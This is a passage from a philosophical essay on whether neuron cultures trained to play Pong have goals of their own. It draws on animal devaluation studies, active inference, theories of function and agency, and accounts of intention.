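Other rats don't fit the standard account, in which long training turns actions into habits. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, animals that worked for alcohol were still sensitive to devaluation after at least 100 sessions. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* notes that many studies found no shift to habit even after extensive training. *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning* reports the reverse of the usual order: rats were insensitive to devaluation after two or eight sessions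 and sensitive after sixteen. Insensitivity to an outcome therefore doesn't always come from long practice, which matters for cultures that play for only twenty minutes.

The evidence from people is weaker still. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reports five failed attempts to produce habits by overtraining. In one experiment, students responded to signals by pressing a foot pedal to avoid a mild shock to the wrist on the same side. One group practised with each signal twice, and the other group practised 33 times. The experimenters then disconnected the electrode on one wrist, told the students that no more shocks would come there, and counted how often they still pressed the pedal on that side. The group with more practice didn't press it more often.

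Two of the five experiments were attempts to repeat a 2009 study by Tricomi and colleagues, the only earlier demonstration of overtraining in people. In that study, volunteers who trained for three days kept pressing a key for a snack after eating their fill of it, while those who trained for one day pressed less. In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) count three failures to replicate the study, including the one by de Wit and colleagues, and then add their own.

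Vázquez-Millán and colleagues tested 107 students and used money instead of snacks, so that after devaluation one of the rewards meant losing money. Three days of training produced no more habit than one day. Most participants adjusted their responses. Those who didn't were more likely to have misunderstood the instructions or to be people for whom the devaluation had been less effective. The researchers also reanalysed data from two of the earlier studies and found the same link between weak devaluation and apparent habit.

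Someone who keeps pressing for a snack after the snack has been devalued may be acting out of habit, or may want to take it home. Continued responding is therefore much harder to interpret than an immediate drop after devaluation, which is good evidence that the response depended on the outcome.

### When the action stops mattering

Devaluation changes the desire, while contingency degradation changes the facts the belief is about by making the outcome equally likely with or without the action.

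Suppose that in any second in which a rat presses, it has a 5% chance of getting a pellet, and that pellets never arrive otherwise. One can measure how much difference pressing makes by subtracting one probability from the other:

P(pellet, given a press) − P(pellet, given no press) = 5% − 0% = 5 percentage points.

The experimenter then adds free pellets, with a 5% chance of one in each second without a press. Food still follows pressing as often as before, but pressing no longer makes food more likely. A rat that presses because it believes pressing produces pellets should slow down, while a rat whose pressing depends only on how often food follows it should carry on.

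Free food also fills the rat up and gives it a reason to spend time at the food tray. In a better version, the rat learns two actions with different rewards, such as pressing a lever for pellets and pulling a chain for sugar water, and the experimenter then gives away only the pellets. Fullness or distraction should affect both actions, while a belief about what the lever does should affect only lever pressing.

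Even this version is less decisive than devaluation. The rat keeps receiving food throughout, so it keeps learning, and free pellets may strengthen whatever else it is doing. Pressing could decline slowly because other habits compete with it.

An omission schedule goes further by making the response cancel the food. Heyes and Dickinson describe a pigeon that had learned to associate a small visual signal with food. It pecked at the signal, although the food would have come anyway. The experimenters then withheld the food whenever the bird pecked. The pecking died away, so food followed the signal again, and the pecking came back. The bird went through this cycle twice in 40 trials.

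If the bird had been pecking because it believed that pecking brought food, getting food by holding back should have weakened that belief. Instead, each time it got food by holding back, it returned to pecking. Heyes and Dickinson conclude that the behaviour wasn't rational. That seems right, since the bird did the opposite of what it would have had reason to do if it held that belief and wanted food.

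### Reactive, sentient and intentional behaviour

Several of the Pong researchers have drawn a similar distinction in mathematical terms. Friston, Salvatori and colleagues (2023), in *Active Inference and Intentional Behaviour*, with Kagan among the authors, divide behaviour into three kinds:

- *Reactive* behaviour responds to the present input without anticipating what the response will lead to. A thermostat is their example. They also include learning systems that look up the stored value of each action in a table, as System A does.
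- *Sentient* behaviour depends on predictions of the sensory consequences of acting. They suggest that insects might be capable of it.
- *Intentional* behaviour aims at a particular end state, which may be many steps away, and works backwards from it to decide what to do now. They suggest that mammals might be capable of it.

These are technical definitions, and "sentient" again implies nothing about feeling. The definition of "intentional" is demanding. Friston and colleagues say a baby could not meet it, because it lacks a precise enough model of the hidden states of the world.

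In their account, a sentient agent gives each possible course of action u a score called expected free energy:

G(u) = risk + ambiguity.

Risk is the distance between the input the agent expects and the input it prefers. Ambiguity is how unpredictable the input would be even if the agent knew what state the world was in. The agent chooses u with probability proportional to e^(−G(u)), so it is more likely to choose options with lower scores. If moving left scores 1 and moving right scores 3, it moves left 88% of the time.

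An intentional agent adds a penalty, H(u), for any action u that would make the end state unreachable, and chooses each action with probability proportional to e^(−G(u) − H(u)). If moving left leads to a dead end and H is 10, the agent now moves left about 0.03% of the time.

It finds the dead ends by working backwards. Suppose a ball in an eight-column game will land in column 6 after three more moves, and the paddle can shift by one column per move. The paddle has to end in column 6, so one move earlier it has to be in columns 5 to 7, and one move before that in columns 4 to 8. A paddle now in column 3 therefore has to move right immediately. An agent that looks only one move ahead can't tell its options apart until it's too late.

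Planning backwards from the goal saves a lot of searching. Friston and colleagues gave two simulated agents 100 versions of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle that involves moving pieces between pegs to reach a target arrangement. The agent without backward planning failed whenever the solution took five or more moves, while the agent that worked backwards solved all of them.

Psychologists set a lower standard for goal-directed action than this one for intention. A rat can pass a devaluation test by knowing that pressing brings pellets and that pellets are bad, without planning backwards through a series of moves. In these terms, the rat only has to be sentient, because a sentient agent predicts what its actions will bring and compares that with what it prefers. Its choices should therefore change as soon as its preferences do.

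Sentient and intentional agents also differ in their goals. A sentient agent has preferences about its input, so in Pong it would try to avoid random pulses. An intentional agent aims for an end state in the hidden causes of that input, so it would try to get the paddle to the ball.

### Simulating the dish

Friston and colleagues simulated a simple version of Pong on a grid five squares wide and six high. The ball moved diagonally one square per step, and the paddle was one square wide. The agent had 30 input channels, one per square. It received random input on all of them when it missed, and got no reward for hitting the ball.

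The agent started with a model of the world as a fixed cycle of 40 states, and had to learn what input went with each state. It had three options at each step, but no information that they moved a paddle. It missed every ball for the first 150 steps, then learned that some states led to unpredictable input, began to avoid them, and produced rallies of up to seven hits. The 512-step run represented about two minutes.

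In a harder version, with a box eight columns wide and four high, the agent took about twice as long to learn, and its best rally was four hits. Friston and colleagues then specified hitting the ball as the agent's intended end state. After about a minute it managed rallies of four to six hits, and after about three minutes it played fluently.

The cultures never played like that, so Friston and colleagues suggest that their behaviour was sentient but not intentional. This is a more modest claim than "goal-directed" might imply, and they deserve credit for making it about their own experiment. But the simulation gives little support for calling the behaviour sentient or for denying that it was intentional.

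Poor play is weak evidence that a system has no intention. The agent that intended to hit the ball also played badly at first, because it had not yet learned how its world worked. A culture might likewise have a goal but lack the knowledge or control to reach it.

The case for calling the cultures sentient has a bigger gap, because Friston and colleagues compared a sentient agent with an intentional one but not with a reactive one. A reactive agent might also have produced short rallies after a minute or two, in which case the resemblance between the simulation and the culture would not be evidence of prediction. The simulated agent also started with a suitable model and only had to fill in the details, and nobody has shown that a culture has such a model.

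They argue against a reactive explanation based on reinforcement by saying that nobody can reward a culture, because "no one knows what any given in vitro neuronal network finds rewarding". But whether something counts as reinforcement depends only on its effect, so experimenters don't need to know in advance what will work. The argument shows that active inference predicted which feedback would train the cells, which supports the theory, but it doesn't show that the cells predicted anything.

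However, one observation could be a sign of prediction. In a caption to a video of a culture playing, Kagan and colleagues note how often the paddle moves to where the ball will end up before the ball has bounced off the far wall. Simply following the ball wouldn't produce this. But the observation comes from one representative video, and a learned response can also look like foresight. If moving up after a certain sequence of pulses has worked in the past, a culture could repeat the movement without representing where the ball is going.

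### What researchers have tried on cultures

The three feedback conditions in Pong resemble these tests, but Kagan and colleagues compared cultures that received different consequences during play. A devaluation test gives every culture the same training, then changes the value of the outcome and measures behaviour before the culture can learn anything new. Both System A and System B would be expected to learn better with one kind of feedback than another.

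The no-feedback condition breaks the link between missing and its usual consequences, as contingency degradation would. It breaks the link from the start of play, so it shows that the link helps a culture improve, but not that a trained culture keeps playing because of it.

Bakkum, Chao and Potter came closer when they replayed training pulses, because the replay broke the link between the pulses and the culture's behaviour. But their experiment also tested what produces learning, and reinforcement, too, works only if it comes after the right response.

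None of these results counts against the cultures having knowledge of outcomes. The Pong design might favour habit, because every hit brought the same burst of pulses, and predictable rewards led to habits in Bouton's rats. But his explanation relies on attention, and it isn't clear what attention would be in cultured neurons.

### A devaluation test for a culture

Pong is poorly suited to this test. There are about 69 rallies in twenty minutes, so a two-minute test would contain only about seven. The burst after a hit also goes to the same eight contacts that signal the ball's position, so any attempt to change the burst's value could directly change how the cells respond to the ball.

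A simpler task would have two signals, each a short train of pulses at its own contacts. When signal 1 arrives, firing in the left motor region is correct and produces outcome X. When signal 2 arrives, firing in the right motor region is correct and produces outcome Y. X and Y are different fixed patterns of pulses, delivered through contacts used for nothing else. Errors produce random pulses, as in Pong.

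X counts as an outcome for this test only if the culture's learning depends on it. To check this, researchers could train other cultures the same way but without X after correct responses. If these cultures learn just as well, X isn't what keeps the response going, and devaluing it would be pointless.

The test itself would have four stages:

1. Train the culture on both signals for ten minutes, and continue only if it meets a standard of accuracy set in advance.
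2. Disconnect its firing from the task. Over the next five minutes, present X about 25 times, followed each time by four seconds of random pulses. Present Y just as often, followed by silence. For half of the cultures, swap the roles of X and Y.
3. Reconnect the task and present both signals for two minutes, with no pulses after any response.
4. Give the culture a new response to learn, with X as the consequence in some trials and Y in others, to check whether X has really lost its value.

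The second stage corresponds to making a rat sick after it eats a pellet. If the culture's responses are habits, it should respond to both signals equally well in the third stage. If they depend on the outcome the culture expects and that outcome's present value, correct responses to signal 1 should decline, starting in the first few trials, while correct responses to signal 2 should not. The simple plasticity explanation of Pong predicts no such difference, provided that the pulses in the second stage don't change the trained connections.

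The neurons may well not act because of the outcome. Strong random pulses after X could weaken the connections between signal 1 and the left motor region, which would reduce the response without any expectation of X. Researchers could test this by training a second set of cultures with the outcomes exchanged, so that signal 1 leads to Y and signal 2 leads to X. If the neurons act because of the outcome, devaluing X should now reduce responses to signal 2. If it reduces responses to signal 1 in both sets, the pulses have weakened those connections.

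Another difficulty is that a devaluation as slow as the one used with the mice could take longer than the learning lasts. Pong cultures seemed to relearn the game in every session, and the trained organoids lost their improvement after 45 minutes of rest. Comparing two signals within one culture helps, because general forgetting should affect both.

A culture might fail the test for reasons other than habit. The fourth stage guards against the mistake that Vázquez-Millán and colleagues found in research on people. It has to work for each culture, because an average can hide many cultures in which X never lost its value. Heyes and Dickinson describe rats that learned to work for sugar solution when hungry. When the experimenters made them thirsty instead, the rats adjusted only if they had already tasted the solution while thirsty. A culture might likewise need more, or different, experience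 of X than the second stage provides before X's changed value can affect what it does.

A culture that predicted only one step ahead could also fail. It might expect X after a correct response, but not the random pulses that now follow X. Starting the random pulses before X ends would reduce this problem, because X would then be unpredictable.

If the cultures learn only from the random pulses after errors, the test would have to devalue something unpleasant, as de Wit and colleagues did when they disconnected the electrode. Researchers can't tell a culture that a shock is no longer coming, but they could follow errors on each signal with a different irregular pattern of pulses, then repeat one of the patterns outside the task until the culture's response to it stabilises. If the culture had avoided that pattern because it was unpredictable, and if it acts because of outcomes, it should stop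 acting to avoid the pattern even before it makes another error.

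## Whose goal would it be?

A culture that passed the devaluation test would be acting because of an outcome, but a researcher would have picked that outcome. Kagan and colleagues' phrase "externally defined goal-directed behavior" could mean that the culture has a goal that came from outside, or that only the people who built the game have one.

A goal set by someone else can become one's own. Parents often decide that a child will learn the piano, and some of these children play all their lives because they love it. But if a guide dog stops at kerbs for praise or from habit, with no idea of traffic, then crossing safely is its trainer's goal and not its own. Likewise, hitting the ball may be only the researchers' goal, while the culture at most pursues the pulses that follow.

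In such cases, some philosophers hold that what a behaviour is for depends on how it arose. Others hold that a goal is a system's own if pursuing it helps the system continue to exist.

### Past consequences

The American psychologist B. F. Skinner thought that statements about purpose were about the past. In *Science and Human Behavior* (1953), he argued that people act because similar behaviour had certain consequences before, not because of consequences still to come. On this view, a man looking for his glasses is behaving in ways that have previously led to finding them.

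If Skinner was right, the firing of cultured neurons has a purpose as soon as its consequences have reinforced it. It wouldn't matter that researchers arranged those consequences, since other people also arrange many of the consequences that shape a human life. But on his account, a rat that presses a lever because it wants food has the same purpose as one that presses out of habit and would refuse the food. His account explains how habits come to look purposeful, but it leaves out the first rat's desire for food.

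Larry Wright's formula, that X is for Z if X is there because it does Z, also depends on the past, but it is too broad. Garson (2012), in *Function, Selection, and Construction in the Brain*, recounts a counterexample that Christopher Boorse made famous in 1976. A hose in a laboratory leaks poisonous gas, and anyone who tries to mend it passes out. The leak persists because it knocks people out, so Wright's formula would make that its function, but nobody thinks it is.

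Karen Neander and Ruth Millikan independently proposed a remedy in the early 1980s. A trait's function is the effect for which selection favoured it over alternatives. The leak has no function, because selection didn't favour it over any alternative. Their proposal also explains how a part can fail. A heart too diseased to pump still has the function of pumping, because the disease doesn't change why hearts exist. Likewise, if the function of a trained connection in a culture is to move the paddle up when the ball is above, it would malfunction if it moved the paddle down instead.

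Millikan also applies the idea to learning. When a reward leads an animal to repeat one behaviour rather than others, she treats each repetition as a copy of an earlier one, so the behaviour acquires a function of its own. She also allows a thing to get its function from the mechanism that produced it. If a chameleon takes on a pattern that no chameleon has ever had, the pattern is still for camouflage, because the skin mechanism that produced it is for camouflage and does its job by producing patterns.

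In a dish, a firing pattern that recurs because a burst followed it would have the function of causing bursts. It might also derive a second function from the synaptic machinery that produced it, which presumably evolved to fit an animal's behaviour to its surroundings. But the dish contains no animal for the pattern to serve, so it is hard to say what that second function would be.

### Competition between synapses

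Synapses don't copy themselves, so Millikan's account gives them new functions only indirectly. Garson (2016), in *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function*, considers this restriction arbitrary. He defines a trait's function as whatever activity helped it reproduce more, or simply last longer, than its rivals in a population.

The members of a population have to affect one another's chances. Hard rocks on a beach outlast soft ones, but hardness isn't their function, because the fate of one rock makes no difference to the others. Experiments on kittens in the 1960s showed that synapses can compete. When researchers covered one eye of a newborn kitten for a few months, most cells in its visual cortex came to respond only to the open eye. If the kitten could see with neither eye, the cells remained responsive to both, so disuse alone couldn't explain the loss. The active synapses had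 displaced the inactive ones, and Garson concludes that the survivors acquired the function of carrying visual information.

Another kind of plasticity follows Hebb's rule, named after the psychologist Donald Hebb: when one neuron repeatedly helps to fire another, the connection between them gets stronger. Garson holds that this creates no new function, because the connection can strengthen without outcompeting anything else. Almost any connection that forms through activity makes its own future activity more likely, so attributing functions to all of them would repeat the mistake about the leaking hose.

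Kagan and colleagues suggest that the cultures that played Pong may learn through Hebbian plasticity interacting with homeostatic plasticity, which keeps a neuron's overall activity within a steady range. Hebb's rule alone would give the strengthened connections no new function, because it wouldn't make connections compete. Homeostatic plasticity could make them compete, since if a neuron holds its total input steady, one connection can strengthen only if others weaken. Researchers could test for this by stimulating one group of a neuron's inputs and checking whether the other group weakens more than it does when neither is stimulated, the same comparison that showed competition in kittens.

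The culture's responses might have functions even if its synapses don't. Garson also counts learning by trial and error as selection. The paddle can't go up and down at once, so a tendency to move it up when the ball is above competes with a tendency to move it down. If feedback preserved the first tendency instead of the second, the first has a function.

That function could be both to hit the ball and to bring on predictable pulses. Hits triggered the pulses, and on this explanation the pulses preserved the response, so both effects contributed. Similarly, a heart's function is to move blood and thereby to deliver oxygen. Reversing the feedback could show which of the two effects a culture steers towards, but it couldn't change why a response learned under the original rules exists.

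A function of this sort doesn't necessarily benefit the system. Garson suggests that in drug addiction, a brain structure may be working properly by the standard of selection among synapses but badly by the standard of natural selection. Having a function also doesn't imply having a goal. The heart has a function, and a synapse may have one too, but neither pursues anything.

### Learning what a signal indicates

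The American philosopher Fred Dretske tried to explain how learning turns mere behaviour into action. *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin, 2022) illustrates his theory with a bird that learns to eat red pellets. Seeing a red pellet puts the bird's visual system into a certain state. Pecking in that state brings tasty food, so the state comes to cause pecking, partly because it correlates with red pellets. Dretske held that the state then represents the pellets, and that the bird's pecking is an action governed by something like a belief.

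His conditions fit a Pong culture quite well:

1. An internal state goes with some feature of the surroundings. When the ball is above the paddle, pulses at a particular contact produce a particular pattern of firing.
2. The system learns to respond in a certain way when it is in that state. The culture comes to fire in the region that moves the paddle up.
3. It learns this partly because the state goes with that feature.

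Researchers could test the third condition by sending the cultures position pulses recorded from a different game, while keeping the usual consequences for hits and misses. If the cultures improved just as much, the link between the pulses and the ball wouldn't be helping them learn. Rallies were longer when the team added information about the ball, which suggests that the link does help.

People created the link between the pulses and the ball, but Dretske's conditions only require that the link exists and contributes to learning. The conditions do rule out systems whose responses come from evolution or design alone, such as a thermostat or the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer.

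On Dretske's account, a culture that met all three conditions would be acting on a belief about the ball. This seems too much to conclude from a learned reflex. Butlin also thinks the conditions are too easy to meet, and gives a computer program as an example.

### Functions without goals

AlexNet, an artificial neural network from 2012, sorts images into 1,000 categories. During training, it assigned a probability to each category for a given image. An algorithm then adjusted its connections to make the correct label more likely next time. Some internal pattern came to correlate with pictures of pandas and, because of that correlation, came to produce the answer "panda". AlexNet therefore meets Dretske's conditions. But it doesn't seem to be trying to achieve anything, and Butlin compares it to a heart, which performs a function without having a goal.

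In his view, it lacks sensitivity to instrumental value, which an action has when it makes something good possible later. AlexNet's answer doesn't affect which image comes next. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, a program's actions change the situations it faces, and a good action may bring no immediate reward.

Q-learning, a standard method, shows how a program can learn the worth of such an action. The program keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total reward to expect after taking action a in situation s. After each action it corrects the estimate in proportion to an error,

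R + γ × Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a).

R is the reward just received, Q(s′, a′) is the estimate for the best action in the next situation, and γ is a discount on later rewards.

Suppose γ is 0.9, every estimate starts at 0, and each correction removes half of the error. In situation 1, grabbing brings a reward of 1 and ends the round. Waiting brings no reward but leads to situation 2, where striking brings 10. The first time the program waits and then strikes, its estimate for striking rises to 5. The next time it waits, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, so its estimate for waiting rises to 2.25. This is already more than the reward of 1 for grabbing, although no reward has come immediately after waiting.

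For Butlin, a system has goals when this kind of learning explains what it does. The goals belong to the whole system, because only the whole system carries out a sequence of actions. A system can have goals even if people chose its reward. One of his examples of an agent is a program that learned to play Atari games with the score as its reward. A language model that has only learned to predict the next word isn't an agent by his standard, because its guesses during training don't affect the text it sees next. But he describes how a chatbot built on such a model could become one, by predicting users' replies and using those predictions to choose what to say.

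Butlin also excludes most programs that solve "bandit" problems, in which a learner repeatedly picks from the same options, like a gambler facing a row of slot machines, because the programs' choices bring rewards but never change the situation. System A, the lever-presser that stored one number for the value of pressing, was this kind of learner.

Pong has the right structure for a goal in Butlin's sense, because each movement of the paddle changes the pulses that come next. A two-step task could test whether cultures make use of that structure. When signal 1 arrives, firing on the right immediately brings a short predictable burst. Firing on the left brings only signal 2, but a correct response to signal 2 brings a much longer burst. If each response depends only on what immediately follows it, the culture should learn to fire on the right. A culture that learned to fire on the left would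 be sensitive to instrumental value, provided that signal 2 did not also reinforce firing on the left in cultures for which it led to no burst.

Passing that test wouldn't show that the culture wants the longer burst. Butlin says he isn't trying to separate goal-directed behaviour from habit. A Q-learning program, like System A, stores only the values of its actions, so it would have a goal by his standard but fail a devaluation test.

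### Swampman

The philosopher Donald Davidson described the best-known difficulty for historical accounts in 1987. He imagined lightning striking a dead tree in a swamp while he stood beside it. The lightning destroys him and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical copy of him. The copy, Swampman, walks home, greets Davidson's friends and appears to get on with his work. Since nothing in Swampman is the result of selection or learning, historical accounts imply that his heart isn't for pumping blood and that he has no goals.

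Butlin accepts that Swampman wouldn't be an agent immediately, though presumably he would become one as he learned. A different reply is that a theory of function describes what functions are in the actual world, and needn't agree with our intuitions about freak accidents. Garson compares such theories to the discovery that water is H₂O, which was a finding about water rather than an analysis of what people meant by the word.

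This second reply is more convincing about function than about purpose. If Swampman heard that the food in Davidson's fridge had gone off, he would leave it alone, as Davidson would have done. He would therefore pass a devaluation test within an hour of coming into existence, and it is hard to see what his desire for lunch lacks. History explains why a system has a disposition, but the devaluation test concerns what is producing its behaviour now, which is the same for Swampman as it was for Davidson.

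A close software counterpart to Swampman is a program trained by supervised learning, as AlexNet was, to copy the recorded moves of another program that learned by reinforcement. Butlin denies that the imitator is an agent, however well it plays, because its own learning was never sensitive to the later effects of its moves.

An ordinary copy of a trained program is less of a problem for a historical account. The original's training explains why the copy has its settings, and the account can allow the copy to inherit the original's functions. The same would apply if engineers could one day print a culture with the connections of a trained one. A culture would be in Swampman's position only if it grew those connections by chance.

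### Needing to survive

Hans Jonas, a German-born philosopher, argued in a 1953 essay that cybernetics confused serving a purpose with having one. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow's account of purpose required only sensors, movement and feedback connecting them. A homing torpedo has all of these, but it serves the purpose of whoever fired it. An animal also has needs, because it must keep taking in and using matter to go on existing, while a machine still exists when it is switched off. For Jonas, this is why an animal's success or failure matters to the animal itself.

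In the 1970s, the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela described more exactly what living things do to keep existing. They called a system autopoietic, or self-producing, if it is a network of processes that makes its own components and maintains its own boundary (*Toward aitiopoietic cognition*, 2025). A cell makes the molecules of its membrane, and the membrane holds together the reactions that make those molecules. According to *Genealogies of organizational closure* (2026), this idea moved beyond feedback to a closed organisation of material production, and ended in equating life with mind. *Wetware network-based AI* (2026) reports that researchers in this tradition use "autonomy" to mean self-production combined with self-regulation.

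At first Maturana and Varela thought that purposes existed only in observers' descriptions. Varela later changed his mind. In a 2002 essay with Andreas Weber that drew on Jonas, he argued that a self-producing system really does have a purpose, which is to continue.

Ezequiel Di Paolo pointed out in 2005 that self-production isn't enough. A cell either produces itself or doesn't, so by that definition being half-starved is no worse than being well fed. He added a requirement he called adaptivity, which is that the system must register when it is nearing the limits of what it can survive and act to move away from them.

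In 2009 Xabier Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde set out three conditions for agency. Applied to some familiar examples, they seem to give these results:

| Condition | Bacterium swimming towards sugar | Homing torpedo | Culture playing Pong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuality: the system produces itself and so sets itself apart from its surroundings | Yes | No | Each cell does; the network does only in part |
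| Asymmetry: it regulates its exchanges with its surroundings instead of only undergoing them | Yes | Yes | Yes, through the interface |
| Normativity: it does so by a standard that comes from its own survival | Yes | No | Not in the game |

In a 2017 paper on purpose in biology, Matteo Mossio and Leonardo Bich base the standard on how organisms are organised. Each part controls some flow of matter or energy and depends on other parts for its upkeep. The heart, for example, pumps the blood that feeds the heart's own muscle. The organism's activity thus helps to create the conditions for its own existence, and that existence is the activity's purpose. Because their account depends on what a heart does now rather than what ancestral hearts did, it avoids Zerella's complaint about historical explanations and implies that Swampman has goals from his first breath.

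Garson mentions Mossio among theorists who hold that certain feedback loops can create functions without selection. Such theories have to deal with cases like panic attacks, which make people anxiously monitor their bodies and so bring on more attacks. Mossio and Bich reasonably answer that the attacks sustain themselves but do nothing to sustain the person.

The cells in a culture are alive and maintain themselves. They also support one another to some extent. The human neurons grew among glial cells called astrocytes, which Kagan and colleagues describe as critical for the neurons' long-term functioning. But researchers keep cultures alive for months in nutrient-rich fluid, and a culture gets the same fluid whether it hits the ball or misses. If a goal is a system's own only when pursuing it helps the system to survive, hitting the ball isn't the culture's own goal, even if it gets better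 at it.

That could change if a pump delivered glucose only after hits, because hitting the ball would then help to keep the culture alive. To meet Di Paolo's requirement, the culture would also have to adjust its play as glucose ran low, before its cells were damaged. If it did, there would be a good case for calling the goal its own, even though engineers had set it. On this view, it matters less that people chose Pong than that nothing in the game affects the culture's survival.

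### A pattern that keeps itself going

Takashi Ikegami's group at the University of Tokyo has suggested that a culture may maintain something other than its cells. Sinapayen and colleagues in the group had proposed that networks learn whatever firing ends their stimulation. Living cultures learned to escape some stimuli and ignore others, which *Neural Autopoiesis* interprets as self-regulation. The paper proposes that a network draws a boundary in this way, treating neurons it can control as part of itself and those it can't as outside.

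*Organizational closure through regenerative signaling as a possible basis for conscious awareness* (2026) uses "neural autopoiesis" in a related way, for loops in which neural signals regenerate one another. In both cases, a pattern of activity is what persists.

If the Tokyo group is right, a culture's own goal would be to keep its activity free of disturbances it can't control. In Pong, it would pursue hits only because misses bring such disturbances, which fits the suggestion that the ball matters only to the researchers. But a culture that fails to avoid stimulation doesn't die. Its activity changes, and the new pattern may be just as stable. Sinapayen and colleagues' timing rule would also produce both the learning and the ignoring whether or not the culture had a self to protect. To count as maintaining a pattern, the culture would need to restore it after different kinds of disturbance,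 and something else in the culture ought to depend on that pattern.

### Ends that don't help anyone survive

People pursue many goals that do nothing to keep them alive, and some that kill them. A hunger striker refuses food for a political cause. A hospital patient on a drip is fed whether or not she wins at chess, just as the culture is fed however well it plays Pong, but winning is still her goal.

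Defenders of self-maintenance can say that only a self-maintaining system can have goals, without saying that each goal must help it survive. The hunger striker can then care about justice because she is a living being to whom things matter. This view is more plausible, but it removes the argument against the culture having a goal. If the patient's chess doesn't need to feed her, hitting the ball doesn't need to feed the neurons either. The culture would have to lack a goal for some other reason, such as its limited unity or its inability to respond to its own needs.

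Defenders could instead broaden their account of what people maintain. Barandiaran and Di Paolo have argued that habits and ways of life can also sustain themselves, so a hunger striker might preserve her identity as an activist even though doing so harms her body. An account like this may be true of people. Without limits, though, it would again face the problem of panic attacks, because almost any repeated activity helps to sustain some pattern.

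Kiefer (2025), in *On the possibility of deep alignment*, keeps the idea that motivation has to arise within a living system but denies that self-preservation is its essence. He points out that organisms alter the settings they regulate, as people do when they change their habits, and that social animals often act selflessly. He compares rigidly preserving one's present form to cancer. In his account, a tendency towards variety, or entropy, drives living things within the constraints of their bodies and learning.

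One of the measures he discusses is empowerment, which is high when a system's actions have many different and reliable effects. If A is the action and S the state that follows, the amount of information that one carries about the other is

I(S; A) = H(S) − H(S | A),

where H(S) is the uncertainty about the next state and H(S | A) is what remains once the action is known. Empowerment is the highest value that this can reach for any mix of actions. Suppose a culture fires left or right equally often, and the next pulse comes from an upper or a lower contact. If its firing determines the contact, H(S) is 1 bit and H(S | A) is 0, so the culture has 1 bit of control. If the researchers replay pulses from another session, H(S | A) is also 1 bit and its control is zero. A culture driven by empowerment would prefer the first arrangement even though neither helps it to survive.

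The Tokyo group's cultures acted on input they could control and ignored the rest, which is somewhat as Kiefer's account would predict. But the timing rule predicts this too, and Kiefer offers no experiment to distinguish the two explanations. His standard is also very broad. He accepts that it makes plankton "deeply aligned" with human beings, because they too have real motivation, and by the same standard living neurons in a dish would probably have some. That would mean the culture could have goals, but it wouldn't make hitting the ball one of them.

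## What does commitment over time add to optimisation?

A system could have a goal of its own and still swap it for another a moment later. On a more demanding view, a purpose is a goal that a system holds over time and that guides its later choices, as the saver's plan to buy a house guides choices about holidays and banks. Holding a goal in this way is commitment. It adds to optimisation by letting a past decision settle what a system does now, even when a fresh comparison would favour something else. But the best argument for committing is that it gets better results, so commitment and optimisation are less opposed than they look. The Pong experiment gave the cultures no opportunity to show whether they could commit to a goal.

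### Why decide in advance?

People form intentions for next week even though they could decide everything as it comes up. The philosopher Michael Bratman, in *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), gives two reasons. Thinking takes time, and people may have little of it when they need to act. They also have to coordinate each action with their other actions and with what other people are doing.

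His example is an intention to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday evening, which means he must work out how to get from the hotel to the airport. He could take the afternoon limousine, but he already plans to meet a friend that afternoon. That leaves a cab or a bus, and he chooses between them by weighing speed and convenience against cost. His choice still depends on his desires and beliefs, but his earlier decisions determined which options he had to choose between.

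An intention also resists reconsideration, though not absolutely. Bratman has to think again if he learns that he can't fly on Sunday, because nobody can rationally intend what they believe they can't do, but he doesn't need to if he discovers another reason for flying. It is harder to say what to do in cases in between, such as whether someone who has decided to go to the theatre, and learns on the way that a string quartet is playing nearby, should stop and compare the two.

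Suppose the quartet would be worth £5 more to her than the theatre, but comparing them again and rearranging her evening would be £8 worth of trouble. She would change her mind if she reconsidered, but reconsidering isn't worth it. Working this out each time would take much of the thinking she is trying to avoid, so people mostly rely on habits about when to reconsider. Bratman judges these habits by how well they help satisfy a person's rational desires in the long run. If her habit of not reconsidering in such cases is a good one, it is reasonable for her to follow it and go to the theatre.

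It can therefore be reasonable for a person to act on an intention even if they would reasonably have abandoned it had they thought again. Bratman considers this central to being committed to an action. Donald Davidson had compared an intention to an interim report on what seems best given a person's current beliefs, which they have no reason to stick to once those beliefs change. Bratman thinks this comparison overlooks the reasons for keeping intentions stable.

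Some philosophers argue that intentions are just combinations of beliefs and desires. Cariani, in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, replies that this hardly matters to someone designing an artificial agent, because intentions play a different role from desires whatever they consist of. The same seems true of a culture, where one would look for something that plays that role.

### A definition in symbols

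Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque, two computer scientists, tried to state exactly when an agent may drop a goal. In 1990 Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment*, built their theory on a "persistent goal". For an agent x and a condition p, the definition is

P-GOAL(x, p) = GOAL(x, LATER p) ∧ BEL(x, ¬p) ∧ BEFORE[BEL(x, p) ∨ BEL(x, □¬p), ¬GOAL(x, LATER p)].

The symbols ∧, ∨ and ¬ mean "and", "or" and "not", and □ means "always". LATER p means that p is false now but will be true at some point. BEFORE[q, r] means that if r ever becomes true, q becomes true first. In words, x has a persistent goal that p if:

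1. x has chosen that p should come true later;
2. x believes that p isn't true yet;
3. x will not give up this choice before coming to believe either that p is true or that it never will be.

An intention to do something is then a persistent goal of having done it, having believed just beforehand that one was about to do it. *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation* (Creel, Menzel and Ioerger, 2007) retells a case from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm that shows why the belief is needed. A man drives off to kill his uncle. The plan makes him so agitated that he loses control of the car and kills a pedestrian, who happens to be his uncle. The uncle is dead, as the man wanted, but the man didn't do what he intended, because he didn't know he was about to kill him.

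The third condition is too strict. *Intentions, Commitments and Rationality* (Singh, 1991) gives the counterexample of Joe, who intends to go to Mars but gives up when he realises that he doesn't want to suffer through the training. He hasn't gone to Mars and doesn't think it impossible, so by the definition he never had a persistent goal. Cohen and Levesque also allow an agent to drop a goal when the reason for it lapses, but this may not cover Joe, who wanted to go down in history as a pioneer of space travel and may still want that.

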